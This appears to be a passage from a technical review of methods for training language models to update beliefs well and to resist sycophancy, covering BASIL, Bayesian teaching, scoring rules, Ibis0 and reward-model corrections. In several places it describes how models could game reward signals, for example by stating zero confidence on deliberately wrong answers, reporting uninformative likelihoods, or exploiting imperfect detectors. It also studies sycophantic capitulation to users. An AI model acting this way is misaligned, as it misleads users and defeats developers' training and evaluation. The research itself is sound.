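The posterior implied by a model's own prior and likelihoods can be used to train the model as well as to evaluate it. *BASIL* describes two ways to train with it, both tested only on the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model.

BayesSFT begins with the model's answers in the neutral condition, where no one gives an opinion. For each of the three tasks, the researchers kept the 200 cases in which the stated posterior was closest to the implied one. They trained the model on these 600 cases to give the same posterior whether no one gave an opinion, a stranger did or the user did.

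BayesDPO pairs candidate posteriors for the same case and marks the one closer to the implied posterior as preferred. If the implied posterior is 0.67 and the candidates are 0.70 and 0.86, training favours 0.70. The method doesn't need a human rater or a correct answer.

The table shows how far opinions moved the model's log-odds. The researchers asked each question either once or five times.

| Version | Questions asked | Stranger's opinion | Extra shift for the user | Total shift |
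|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Once | −0.04 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| BayesSFT | Once | 0.66 | 0.12 | 0.78 |
| BayesDPO | Once | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.70 |
| Original | Five times | 0.17 | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| BayesSFT | Five times | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.77 |
| BayesDPO | Five times | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.34 |

BayesSFT removed much of the extra weight the model gave to the user's opinion over a stranger's, but it also made the model defer more to strangers. It increased the total shift when the researchers asked each question five times. BayesDPO reduced the total shift with both ways of asking. Both methods significantly reduced the gap between stated and implied posteriors, whether or not the prompt contained an opinion.

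These targets train a model to give a user's opinion no weight, because the correct answer is the same with and without it. That is reasonable for a model that defers too much, but a model that learned this perfectly would also ignore a user who is right 90% of the time.

A more basic weakness is that training on these targets reinforces any mistake in the model's own likelihoods, such as overestimating how reliable users are. The model could also exploit the targets if researchers recalculated them during training. It could report that the evidence is equally likely whether the claim is true or false, which would make the implied posterior equal to the prior and let the model score perfectly without ever updating. *BASIL* avoided this by basing the targets on answers the model gave before training.

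The measured error can also fall without any improvement in updating. *BASIL* includes a correction that recalibrates a model's priors against known answers and multiplies its posterior odds by the same factor as its prior odds. This reduced the average Bayesian error but left the model's weight of evidence unchanged, so the stated and implied posteriors are as far apart in log-odds as before. Suppose the implied posterior is 0.50 and the stated one is 0.69. If recalibration multiplies both odds by 9, they become 0.90 and 0.95. The gap in probability shrinks from 0.19 to 0.05, although the model has overreacted just as much.

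### Imitating an ideal updater

If researchers design a task with a known prior and likelihoods, they can calculate the correct posterior and train a model to imitate it. Qiu, Sha and colleagues did this with a simulated flight-booking service in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025; published in *Nature Communications* in 2026).

In each of five rounds, the assistant recommends one of three flights, which differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. The user then says which one they prefer. There are 624 possible users, each with fixed preferences, such as a strong preference for short flights and a weak one for low prices. The assistant has to infer these preferences from the user's choices.

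The ideal assistant starts by treating all 624 users as equally likely and applies Bayes' rule after every choice. It predicted 58% of choices on new sets of flights after one round and 81% after five, compared with 33% for random guessing. Most of the language models hardly improved after the first round. Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 45% to 51%, and GPT-4.1 Mini from 40% to 42%. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* notes that models without special training often fall back on simple rules, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option. Base models did no better, so preference training is unlikely to be the main cause of this failure.

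Qiu and colleagues compared two teachers. One always recommended the flight the user preferred. The other, the ideal assistant, often guessed wrong in the early rounds. Each teacher supplied ten conversations per user for supervised fine-tuning. The table shows accuracy after one round and after five.

| Model | Original | Taught with correct answers | Taught by the ideal assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
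| Gemma 2 9B | 37% → 37% | 50% → 61% | 57% → 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36% → 38% | 48% → 62% | 57% → 75% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 37% → 37% | 43% → 53% | 55% → 68% |

The ideal assistant makes mistakes but is a better teacher than one that always gives the correct answer, probably because the correct answers depend on information the student doesn't have. Suppose that, after one round, half the users who fit the evidence would choose flight 2, while the rest would choose flight 1 or 3. The ideal assistant recommends flight 2 every time, while the teacher with the correct answers recommends it only half the time. A student of the second teacher therefore needs many more examples to learn that flight 2 is the best guess.

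The trained models also did better on a hotel task and on web shopping with real products, where no exact Bayesian solution was available. Replacing SFT with DPO gave similar results. However, the users in these experiments always revealed their true preferences and never argued for a false claim, so the models learned to draw more from reliable evidence but did not learn to resist unreliable opinions.

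### What the imitators learned

A model can copy a Bayesian's recommendations without reasoning like one. *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examines how the trained Gemma models arrived at their answers. The "beliefs" in the title are estimates of the user's preferences that the researchers decoded from the models' internal activity, not probabilities the models stated.

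The model taught by the ideal Bayesian assistant agreed with that assistant's recommendations 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the model taught with correct answers. Changing the order of the user's choices made no significant difference to either model. When the model taught by the assistant disagreed with it, the model usually favoured the assistant's second choice over its third.

The researchers then fed the decoded estimates into the ideal assistant's decision rule. For the Bayesian-taught model, this raised agreement only from 84% to 86%, so the model was already making nearly full use of its estimates. Most of its remaining errors came from errors in those estimates. For the model taught with correct answers, agreement rose from 69% to 78%, so it had useful information about the user but did not fully act on it.

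To test whether the models relied on these estimates, Tsvilodub and colleagues replaced part of their internal activity with a pattern that represented a different preference, such as a liking for expensive flights. The Bayesian-taught model correctly changed or kept its recommendation 77% of the time, compared with 52% for the other model and 50% by chance.

The Bayesian-taught model still gave more probability to its chosen flight than the ideal assistant did, perhaps because its training examples contained only the assistant's top choice. It also seemed to gather evidence from the whole conversation at once instead of carrying a posterior from one round to the next. Agreement fell to 68% when the researchers blocked connections so that the model could only combine everything at the end, and to 56% when it could only update step by step.

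### Learning the whole posterior

Teaching a model the whole posterior could avoid the overconfidence that comes from learning only the top choice. *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jagadish and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to a much wider range of problems. A language model wrote short scenarios, such as a sports contest with a few known results, along with questions about them. The model then translated each scenario into a probabilistic program, which specifies how likely different facts and observations are. Running the program gave a posterior for each question.

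The answers were whole numbers from 0 to 100. If p_k is the program's probability for answer k, and q_k is the language model's, the training loss is

−Σ p_k log q_k

The loss is smallest when the two distributions match. Training on only the posterior's average discards information, because an average of 50 could mean either that two teams are known to be equal or that nothing is known about them.

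The dataset contains nearly 15,000 scenarios and 60,000 questions about sports, healthcare and general topics. Training on it made Llama 3 8B more accurate on kinds of problems it had not been trained on, and brought its answers closer to people's. The training also improved calibration on outside tests by more than rescaling the model's probabilities could explain. Training on whole posteriors worked better than training on averages or on answers taken directly from Gemini 3.1 Pro.

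The targets are correct only if the programs' assumptions are. Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers were further from the programs' posteriors than the untrained Llama model's were, perhaps partly because Gemini made different but defensible assumptions. Zhang and colleagues checked their programs against published ones for the same scenarios and found that the posteriors agreed closely, which reduces this concern.

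### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

When researchers can't calculate the right posterior, they can wait to see whether a claim turns out to be true. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability q and the outcome θ, which is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. If the claim is true with probability p, the average score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

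The last term does not depend on q. The other term is smallest, at zero, when q = p, so stating the true probability gives the lowest average score. This makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule. If the penalty were the absolute difference between q and θ, the average would be p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q, which is lowest at q = 0 when p is below 0.5 and at q = 1 when p is above 0.5.

Here p is the probability of the claim given everything in the prompt, so training on the score can also teach a model how much to update. After the user's remark about the Danube, the right probability is 0.27. A model that states 0.70 will score worse by (0.70 − 0.27)², or about 0.18, on average over many such cases. The researchers don't need to know how reliable the user is, as long as they know the facts.

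Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used problems with a known correct posterior, p*, and rewarded the model with 1 − (q − p*)². As derived above, this reward differs on average from one based on outcomes only by a constant, so both have the same optimum. Using the known posterior only removes the effect of chance outcomes on individual rewards. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026) similarly proposes that models playing games with hidden information be rewarded for stating beliefs that match the evidence so far, instead of the hidden truth.

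Sun and colleagues found that training models on beliefs made their beliefs more accurate but didn't always improve their decisions. Training on decisions improved the models' decisions but not their beliefs. Rewarding both could improve both, although the gains depended on asking for beliefs and decisions in the same format as in training.

### When the model also chooses the answer

The derivation assumes that the claim is fixed, but an assistant usually chooses its answer as well as its confidence. If the score rewarded only accurate confidence, the model could exploit it by giving an absurd answer and stating a confidence of 0, which would earn a perfect score.

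A method called RLCR, from Mehul Damani and colleagues at MIT, therefore adds a reward for being right. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula, where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

reward = c − (q − c)²

If an answer is right with probability p and the model states q = p, the average reward is p − p(1 − p), which equals p². This increases with p, so the best policy is to give the answer most likely to be right and state its true probability. An ordinary reward for correctness gives the model no incentive to state that probability, and *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) points out that it encourages models to guess when they are uncertain.

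The logarithmic score is also proper, but its penalties have no upper limit, so combining it with a reward for correctness can favor deliberately wrong answers. A model that has a 50% chance of being right and reports that confidence would receive 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 would receive 0. With the Brier score, the same honest report would receive 0.25 on average. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that models exploit some combined rewards through their stated confidence on practical datasets.

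### Ibis0 and the biological evidence

Igoe and colleagues, most of them at the company Edison Scientific, ran the most detailed test of scoring rules on belief updating. Their dataset, EDB-Bio, contains 96,000 biological hypotheses for training and 6,000 for testing, divided equally among three fields: the effects of drugs on genes in cancer cells, the genes that cancer cells need to survive, and the links between genetic variants and human traits.

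A hypothesis might be that a drug increases the activity of a gene in one type of cancer cell. The researchers know the answer from a published experiment, which they withhold from the model. They instead show it up to 16 related results, such as the drug's effect on the same gene in other cells, mixed with irrelevant ones. The model then gives the probability that the hypothesis is true.

Two versions of the trained model, Ibis0, state this probability in text, either immediately or after written reasoning. For a stated probability p and an outcome θ, their reward is

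1 − (p − θ)²

The training algorithm is a variant of GRPO. Each training question includes 2 to 16 results, so the model learns to give accurate probabilities with different amounts of evidence. The third version, the classifier, trains on the logarithmic score.

The table separates calibration error from discrimination, which is the chance that a randomly chosen true hypothesis receives a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one.

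| Model | Brier score | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.50 | 0.250 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3, no reasoning | 0.334 | 0.310 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3, with reasoning | 0.297 | 0.270 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.288 | 0.260 | 0.74 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.277 | 0.239 | 0.75 |
| Ibis0, no reasoning | 0.193 | 0.032 | 0.77 |
| Ibis0, with reasoning | 0.207 | 0.033 | 0.73 |
| Ibis0, classifier | 0.177 | 0.066 | 0.82 |

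Without training, even the frontier models had worse Brier scores than a forecaster who always answers 0.50. They distinguished strong hypotheses from weak ones, but their probabilities were generally too low. Training nearly eliminated the calibration error and also improved discrimination, though by less. Written reasoning helped the original Qwen3 but not the trained version.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the frontier models because the researchers made half of the hypotheses true, whereas fewer than one in ten results in the original drug and gene-survival data are positive. A model with this information would reasonably start with low probabilities. Claude Opus 5's calibration error was 0.33 and 0.31 in those two fields, but only 0.08 for genetic variants, where the source catalogue consists mainly of positive findings. Telling the models to assume a prior of 0.50 slightly improved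 their calibration but worsened their discrimination. A simple adjustment fitted to known answers reduced Opus 5's Brier score to 0.200, still worse than the classifier's 0.171 after the same adjustment.

The calibration slope, which is 1 when updates are the right size, is better evidence that training improved updating itself, because it doesn't depend on a model's prior. Qwen3 without reasoning had a slope of 0.13 before training, so its updates were about eight times too large, and a slope of 0.89 afterward. The classifier reached only 0.41 despite having the best Brier score, so a model can make good forecasts and still update too much on individual results.

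These slopes are less precise than they look. Random variation in a model's stated probabilities counts as updating and pushes the slope toward 0, which probably exaggerates how much the original Qwen3 overreacted. The calculation also leaves out updates of exactly zero. These made up 68% of updates in the trained model without reasoning, so its slope describes only the 32% of results that changed its stated probability.

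### What carries over to a new field

Igoe and colleagues tested whether this training generalises by training the classifier on two fields and testing it on the third. The table gives Brier scores on the field left out of training.

| Field left out | Original Qwen3 | Trained on the other two | Trained on all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug effects | 0.363 | 0.254 | 0.206 |
| Genes cancer cells need | 0.286 | 0.234 | 0.171 |
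| Genetic variants | 0.351 | 0.299 | 0.154 |

Training on the other two fields always helped, but in two of the three cases the result was still worse than always answering 0.50. Splitting the score into its parts showed that the model kept 58% to 86% of the improvement in calibration but almost none of the improvement in discrimination (−7% to 10%). It had learned how high or low its probabilities should be in general, but not how to judge hypotheses in an unfamiliar field.

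Even the transfer of calibration may partly result from the study's design, since half of the hypotheses in every field are true. A model could learn this proportion from two fields and apply it to the third, as the researchers acknowledge. A stronger test would use a new field in which, say, only 10% of the hypotheses are true.

The researchers also asked models to choose which experiment to look at next. When asked directly, Ibis0 chose no better than the other models, despite its better beliefs. When a separate procedure used Ibis0's probabilities to calculate which experiment would be most informative, the first choice yielded 0.155 bits of information on average, about 2.5 times as much as the best choice by a model asked directly. This agrees with Sun and colleagues' finding that accurate beliefs don't automatically produce good decisions.

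### Penalising predictable drift

He et al. measured entrenchment by how predictable a model's updates were. Kim, Lee et al. (2026) based a training loss on the same principle in *From Drift to Coherence*.

In one experiment, a model answered the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with its previous answers visible. Those answers came from the model itself, so they contained no new information about the question. If the model initially gives option C a probability of 0.60, its probability for C at the tenth answer should still average 0.60 over many runs. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled.

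Putting a few independently sampled answers in the prompt reduced this early drift, and so did fine-tuning with a loss that penalises changes in the average. Kim and colleagues report that the models became more stable and better calibrated without losing accuracy. The loss doesn't require correct answers, but a model could satisfy it by keeping its probabilities fixed whatever it reads.

The experiments didn't include users with opinions, although excessive deference to them can also cause predictable drift. Suppose a model assigns a claim a probability of 0.20, and a user who is right 60% of the time then asserts or denies it. The user will assert it 44% of the time. If the model treats the user as right 90% of the time, its belief will move to 0.69 after an assertion and to 0.03 after a denial. The average is 0.32 rather than 0.20, so a penalty on drift would detect the error.

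The penalty would only work if the assertions came from real users, or from simulated users who were equally unreliable. A model that treats users as right 90% of the time would predict that this user asserts the claim only 26% of the time. Its average belief under that prediction would stay at 0.20, so the penalty would not detect a problem.

### How the signals compare

The methods differ in what they require and how a model might satisfy them without updating well.

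| Training signal | What it requires | Possible shortcut | Tested with users' opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency | The model's own prior and likelihoods | Report likelihoods that justify the posterior | Yes, on one small model |
| Imitating an ideal updater | A known prior and likelihoods, or a program that supplies them | Learn patterns specific to the task | No |
| Proper scoring rules | Outcomes, or known posteriors | Give wrong answers with no confidence, if the combined reward allows it | No |
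| Belief stability | Only the model's own answers | Never change a belief | No |

Proper scoring rules protect best against a model that is consistently wrong, because they score its probabilities against what turns out to be true. They are of little use for moral questions or for predictions that will take years to resolve. Rewarding self-consistency and stability can cover such questions but can't correct a model's mistaken view of how reliable people are. Imitation works well when the evidence follows known rules, which a user's objection rarely does.

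*BASIL* includes the only test with users' opinions, but it presented each opinion in a single prompt, and no user objected to an answer the model had already given. It therefore provides no direct evidence that BayesSFT or BayesDPO reduces capitulation.

The studies described here mostly gave existing models extra training on one kind of task. None used these signals in a full training run for a general assistant. RLCR would be the easiest to add to current training methods, since it can replace the usual reward for checkable answers, but it trains a model's confidence in an answer rather than how the model responds to new evidence.

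In a full run, a scoring rule would also have to compete with raters' preferences. Suppose the reward for agreement increases steadily with the probability q that the assistant gives to the user's claim, up to a maximum of a. If the Brier reward has weight w, the assistant maximises

a × q − w × (q − p)²

The best choice is q = p + a/(2w), as long as this is between 0 and 1. In the Danube example, p is 0.27, and a 60% preference for agreement corresponds to an a of about 0.41. The assistant would state 0.48 with w = 1 and 0.31 with w = 5. A proper scoring rule therefore limits the distortion from preferences but doesn't remove it, and the distortion shrinks as developers give accuracy more weight.

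## Correcting the preference signal

Many qualities of a good answer, such as tact and clarity, can't be scored against an outcome, so developers still need raters' preferences. Some researchers therefore keep preferences as the target of training and try to remove their bias. They adjust the reward, change how a reward model learns from raters' choices, or alter the comparison data.

### A penalty on agreement

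Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia worked out when training amplifies a preference for agreement, and derived the smallest correction that prevents this amplification. For a prompt in which the user states something false, they consider all models that endorse the claim no more often than the starting model did, and look for the one closest, in Kullback-Leibler divergence, to the model that standard training would produce.

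The distance from the standard result depends on the total probability of agreeing answers and on how probability is divided within the agreeing answers and within the rest. The constraint restricts only the total. The closest model therefore keeps the divisions as standard training left them, and lowers the total to the starting rate. This divides the probability weight of every agreeing answer by the same number, which is equivalent to subtracting a constant, λ, from its reward:

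corrected reward = r(y) − λ × A(y)

Here A is 1 for an answer that endorses the false claim and 0 otherwise. At optimisation pressure k, standard training multiplies the odds of agreement by m₁/m₀, where m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(k × r) among agreeing answers and among the rest. The penalty multiplies the odds by exp(−k × λ). The two effects cancel when

λ = (1/k) × log(m₁/m₀)

If m₁ is smaller than m₀, training already reduces agreement and the penalty is zero.

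Suppose again that raters prefer agreement 60% of the time and nothing else affects their choice. At a pressure of 5, m₁/m₀ is 1.5⁵, so λ is 0.41, which equals the gap in reward. With this penalty, a model that initially agrees 30% of the time stays at 30% instead of rising to 76%. Calculating a separate λ for every prompt would take a lot of computation, so the researchers also derive a single penalty for all false claims, but it prevents an increase in agreement only on average.

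To use the penalty, developers must know which prompts contain a false claim, because applying it to every claim would also discourage the model from agreeing with users who are right. Fact-checkers could label settled questions, but many moral and personal claims have no agreed answer. Developers also need a reliable way to detect agreement. Users often imply their views instead of stating them, and a neutral reply can be hard to tell from a mild endorsement. A model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to exploit the detector's errors.

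The penalty also preserves the starting model's faults. It keeps the model's response to the remark about the Danube the same, whether that response is the correct rise in belief from 0.20 to 0.27 or a jump to 0.70 learned during SFT.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia did not train a model with their correction, but an earlier experiment supports the general idea. In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) detected signs of sycophancy inside a reward model using a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activity. Penalising those signs reduced sycophantic behaviour in several open models. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) instead changes the reward model's training, and reports that flattering but wrong answers then had less influence on the model's scores.

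### Discounting biased choices

Standard reward modelling treats every choice by a rater as equally reliable. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, give less weight to choices that a cognitive bias probably influenced. They use a version of the Bradley-Terry model with a rationality parameter, b:

P(A preferred to B) = σ( b × (r(A) − r(B)) )

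With b = 1 this is the ordinary model. With b = 0 the choice is a coin flip and reveals nothing about the rewards. Developers normally use one value for all comparisons, but Horter and colleagues set it separately for each. A language model acting as a judge estimates D, the probability that the rater's choice reflects a bias, and then

b = σ( s × (t − D) )

The threshold t is the value of D at which b equals 0.5, and s controls how sharply b falls around it.

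Suppose four raters compare the same two answers and three choose the biased one. If b = 1 for every choice, the reward model scores the biased answer higher by 1.10, the natural logarithm of 3. If the judge's estimates instead give b = 0.1 for those three choices and b = 0.9 for the fourth, the fourth choice outweighs the other three, and the best fit scores the correct answer higher by about 1.7. Because D depends on the choice as well as the question, a rater who avoids a common trap keeps nearly full weight.

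The researchers tested the method on two sets of questions designed to trigger biases such as anchoring and the gambler's fallacy. BRU has 205 questions covering 8 biases, and CogBias has about 29,000 covering 29. They paired a correct answer with a biased one and simulated human raters, usually by marking the biased answer as preferred three times out of four. They then trained a reward model on these labels and used it to tune Mistral 7B. The table shows how often the tuned model answered CogBias questions correctly.

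| Biased labels per correct label | b fixed at 1 | b set by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Mistral was right 42.4% of the time before tuning, so the method improved it even when most labels were wrong. The method did not significantly change the model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. On BRU, the method reached 49.2%, compared with 9% to 10% for fixed values of b. However, the test contained only 21 questions, and the improvement over the untuned model was not statistically significant.

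The gains depended heavily on how often the judge recognised each bias. Compared with a fixed b, accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 biases that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, but by at most 1 point for the four that it recognised less than 55% of the time. This is a concern for sycophancy, since the judges Bharadwaj and colleagues tested chose sycophantic answers more often than people did. A judge with the same preference might discount raters who chose an honest correction.

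Horter and colleagues did not test the method on raters' preference for agreement. They acknowledge a risk of paternalism in letting a language model reinterpret what people say they prefer, but respond that they do so only where long-running psychological research has found people to be less rational. That defence is weaker for agreement, because a rater may reasonably value a supportive tone.

### Reweighting by the validity of the claim

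Developers can also correct the comparison data before training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that raters' preference for agreement varies with the kind of claim, so they recommend auditing the data and reweighting it to account for this. Their audit labels each claim as valid, partially valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, based on religion or values, or unverifiable, so developers can see whether raters favoured agreement when the user needed correcting.

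Reweighting works well when the raters are right but the mixture of claims is misleading. In the earlier example, users were right about 80% of their claims, so the reward model learned to favour agreement even though raters always chose the correct answer. Counting each comparison about a false claim four times makes agreement and correction win equally often, which cancels the reward for agreement. But it also removes the information that these users are usually right, so a model trained this way might give their claims too little weight.

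When raters favour agreement with false claims, as Chatbot Arena's voters did on invalid moral claims, giving those comparisons more weight makes the problem worse. Developers would have to replace or discount those choices, or ask different raters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest collecting preferences from more representative groups of raters. They did not train a model on reweighted data, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

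An audit of claims would also miss sycophancy that comes from the models that wrote the answers. Blank and colleagues found this kind of sycophancy in OLMo 3, even though the comparisons looked harmless. Developers could look for it by testing how often the models that wrote the preferred and rejected answers give in to users.

### Removing agreement from a reward model

A developer who already has a biased reward model can try to edit it instead of collecting new data. The researchers behind *One Bias After Another* recorded a reward model's internal activity, h, for answers that agreed with a user's suggestion and for answers that did not. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, gives a direction p associated with agreement. They then removed the part of the activity that lies along this direction:

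edited h = h − (p · h) × p

The same procedure worked well against the penalty for hedging. The researchers removed the hedging direction from the five reward models, which then calculated their scores from what remained. Before the removal, adding a hedge to the right answer lowered accuracy by 9 to 31 percentage points. Afterward, it raised or lowered accuracy by less than 4 points. Performance on a general test of reward models stayed about the same.

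The results for agreement were much worse. The table covers one of the reward models, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from the Allen Institute for AI. The "cave rate" is how often a user's wrong suggestion overturned the reward model's correct ranking, and the "help rate" is how often a right suggestion fixed a wrong ranking.

| Questions | Cave rate before | Cave rate after | Help rate before | Help rate after |
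|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 75.6% | 88.7% | 96.3% | 27.6% |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 50.0% | 36.2% | 82.6% | 37.2% |
| PlausibleQA (general knowledge) | 26.5% | 23.2% | 70.1% | 27.5% |
| BIG-bench (mixed tasks) | 55.4% | 52.4% | 78.0% | 19.6% |

On mathematics, the edited model gave way to wrong suggestions more often and made much less use of right ones. Across all five reward models and four sets of questions, the cave rate fell in 17 of the 20 cases, but the help rate also fell in 18. A test of sycophancy alone would not detect the drop in help rate and would make the method look fairly successful.

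A further test suggests why. The researchers trained a linear classifier on the reward models' internal activity to tell harmful agreement from helpful agreement. It scored between 0.49 and 0.77, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while a similar classifier for answer length scored between 0.84 and 1.00. Removing a single direction therefore cannot reliably suppress agreement with wrong suggestions while preserving agreement with right ones.

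### Bias that moves elsewhere

Correcting one bias can create another, even when the correction works, which Lamparth and colleagues call reward bias substitution. Reward models often favour several features that tend to occur together, so if a developer stops rewarding one, training may push the model towards another. In their experiment, for example, a length penalty made a small Llama model overconfident. The table gives averages over four training runs for each setting.

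| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length, in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia | 56% | 41% |

Training without the penalty had left both accuracy and confidence at their original levels, so the penalty caused both changes. This is probably because hedges make answers longer and reward models already score them lower. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, and sycophancy did not change significantly, so a developer who checked only those measures would have found nothing wrong.

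Researchers usually check a correction by scoring a fixed set of answers with the corrected reward model. Lamparth and colleagues prove that this check cannot show whether the correction worked. They construct four cases with the same reward model, correction and test answers, but different starting models. Training improves quality in the first two cases, but in the second it also creates a new bias. In the third it creates a new bias without improving quality, and in the fourth it lowers quality without creating a new bias. Any score computed on the test answers is identical in all four cases, even one that uses each answer's true quality. The difference appears only in the answers that the trained models write.

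A published correction for length bias reduced the correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04 across pooled answers to many prompts. But best-of-N compares answers to the same prompt, and on mathematics problems the correlation within prompts grew in four of the five reward models. With one of them, accuracy fell by 3.6 percentage points.

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published corrections and found that none came with enough evidence to show a clean improvement. They recommend that developers use the corrected reward to select answers or train a model, with at least two different starting models, and then report changes in answer quality, length, confidence and sycophancy.

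An agreement penalty could also encourage evasive answers. It lowers the score of answers that endorse a false claim, but training still favours whichever remaining answers the reward model scores highest. If raters dislike being contradicted, those may be vague answers that don't correct the user. No experiment described here tested this.

### Measuring both kinds of movement

A good remedy should make a model less responsive to unsupported claims but no less responsive to good evidence. Suppose a model gives a log-odds weight of 2.2 both to a user who is right 60% of the time and to an atlas that is right 90% of the time. That weight is correct for the atlas, but the user's should be 0.41. If a remedy halved both weights, the model's belief in a claim would rise from 0.20 to only 0.43 when either source supported it. The model would pass a test of sycophancy because it would no longer give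 in to the user, but it would also reject the atlas's claim, which it should believe with probability 0.69.

In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured how often four open models yielded and how often they updated. A model yielded if it abandoned a correct answer when the user suggested a wrong one and asked whether it was sure. It updated if it corrected a wrong answer after receiving a reference note with the relevant evidence. Before any intervention, Llama 3.1 8B yielded 70.5% of the time and updated 60.7% of the time.

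The researchers then trained the models with DPO to keep correct answers under pressure, to accept evidence, or both. The table shows the changes for Llama 3.1 8B in percentage points.

| Questions | Yielding, pressure training | Updating, pressure training | Yielding, joint training | Updating, joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | −26.6 | +0.1 | −20.8 | +11.9 |
| PopQA (lesser-known facts) | −41.9 | +9.6 | −46.9 | +13.5 |
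| EX-FEVER (fact-checking) | −32.9 | −53.7 | −26.4 | +0.9 |
| AQuA (mathematics) | −25.9 | −18.3 | +11.1 | +7.3 |

Training against pressure made the model yield less on all four sets, but on fact-checking it reduced justified updating more than unjustified yielding. Justified updating fell almost as much, by 48.9 points, when the user presented the evidence as their own view. On PopQA, the model improved on both measures, so the trade-off is not inevitable. Joint training improved both in 9 of the 16 combinations of model and question set. Qwen3-8B yielded only 17.1% of the time before training meant to reduce yielding, and it yielded more on every set afterward.

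Other interventions, including SFT on the preferred answers and direct changes to the models' internal activity, produced the same trade-off. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad likewise found that remedies which reduce deference to users also reduce deference to reliable sources. They too recommend testing whether a model still updates when it should.

The two rates in Ma and colleagues' test don't fully measure good updating. The reference notes always supported the right answer, so a model that accepted every note would get a perfect updating score. Adding misleading notes from sources of known reliability would show whether a model does this. Recording the change in log-odds would show whether a model updated by the right amount, even when its answer stayed the same.

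The test should also allow replies of a realistic length. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) counted both corrected errors and abandoned correct answers, and found that the balance between them depends on how much a model can write before answering. When a model has space to reason, even a challenge that contains no information can help it find its own mistake. A remedy that makes a model ignore every "Are you sure?" would prevent those corrections.
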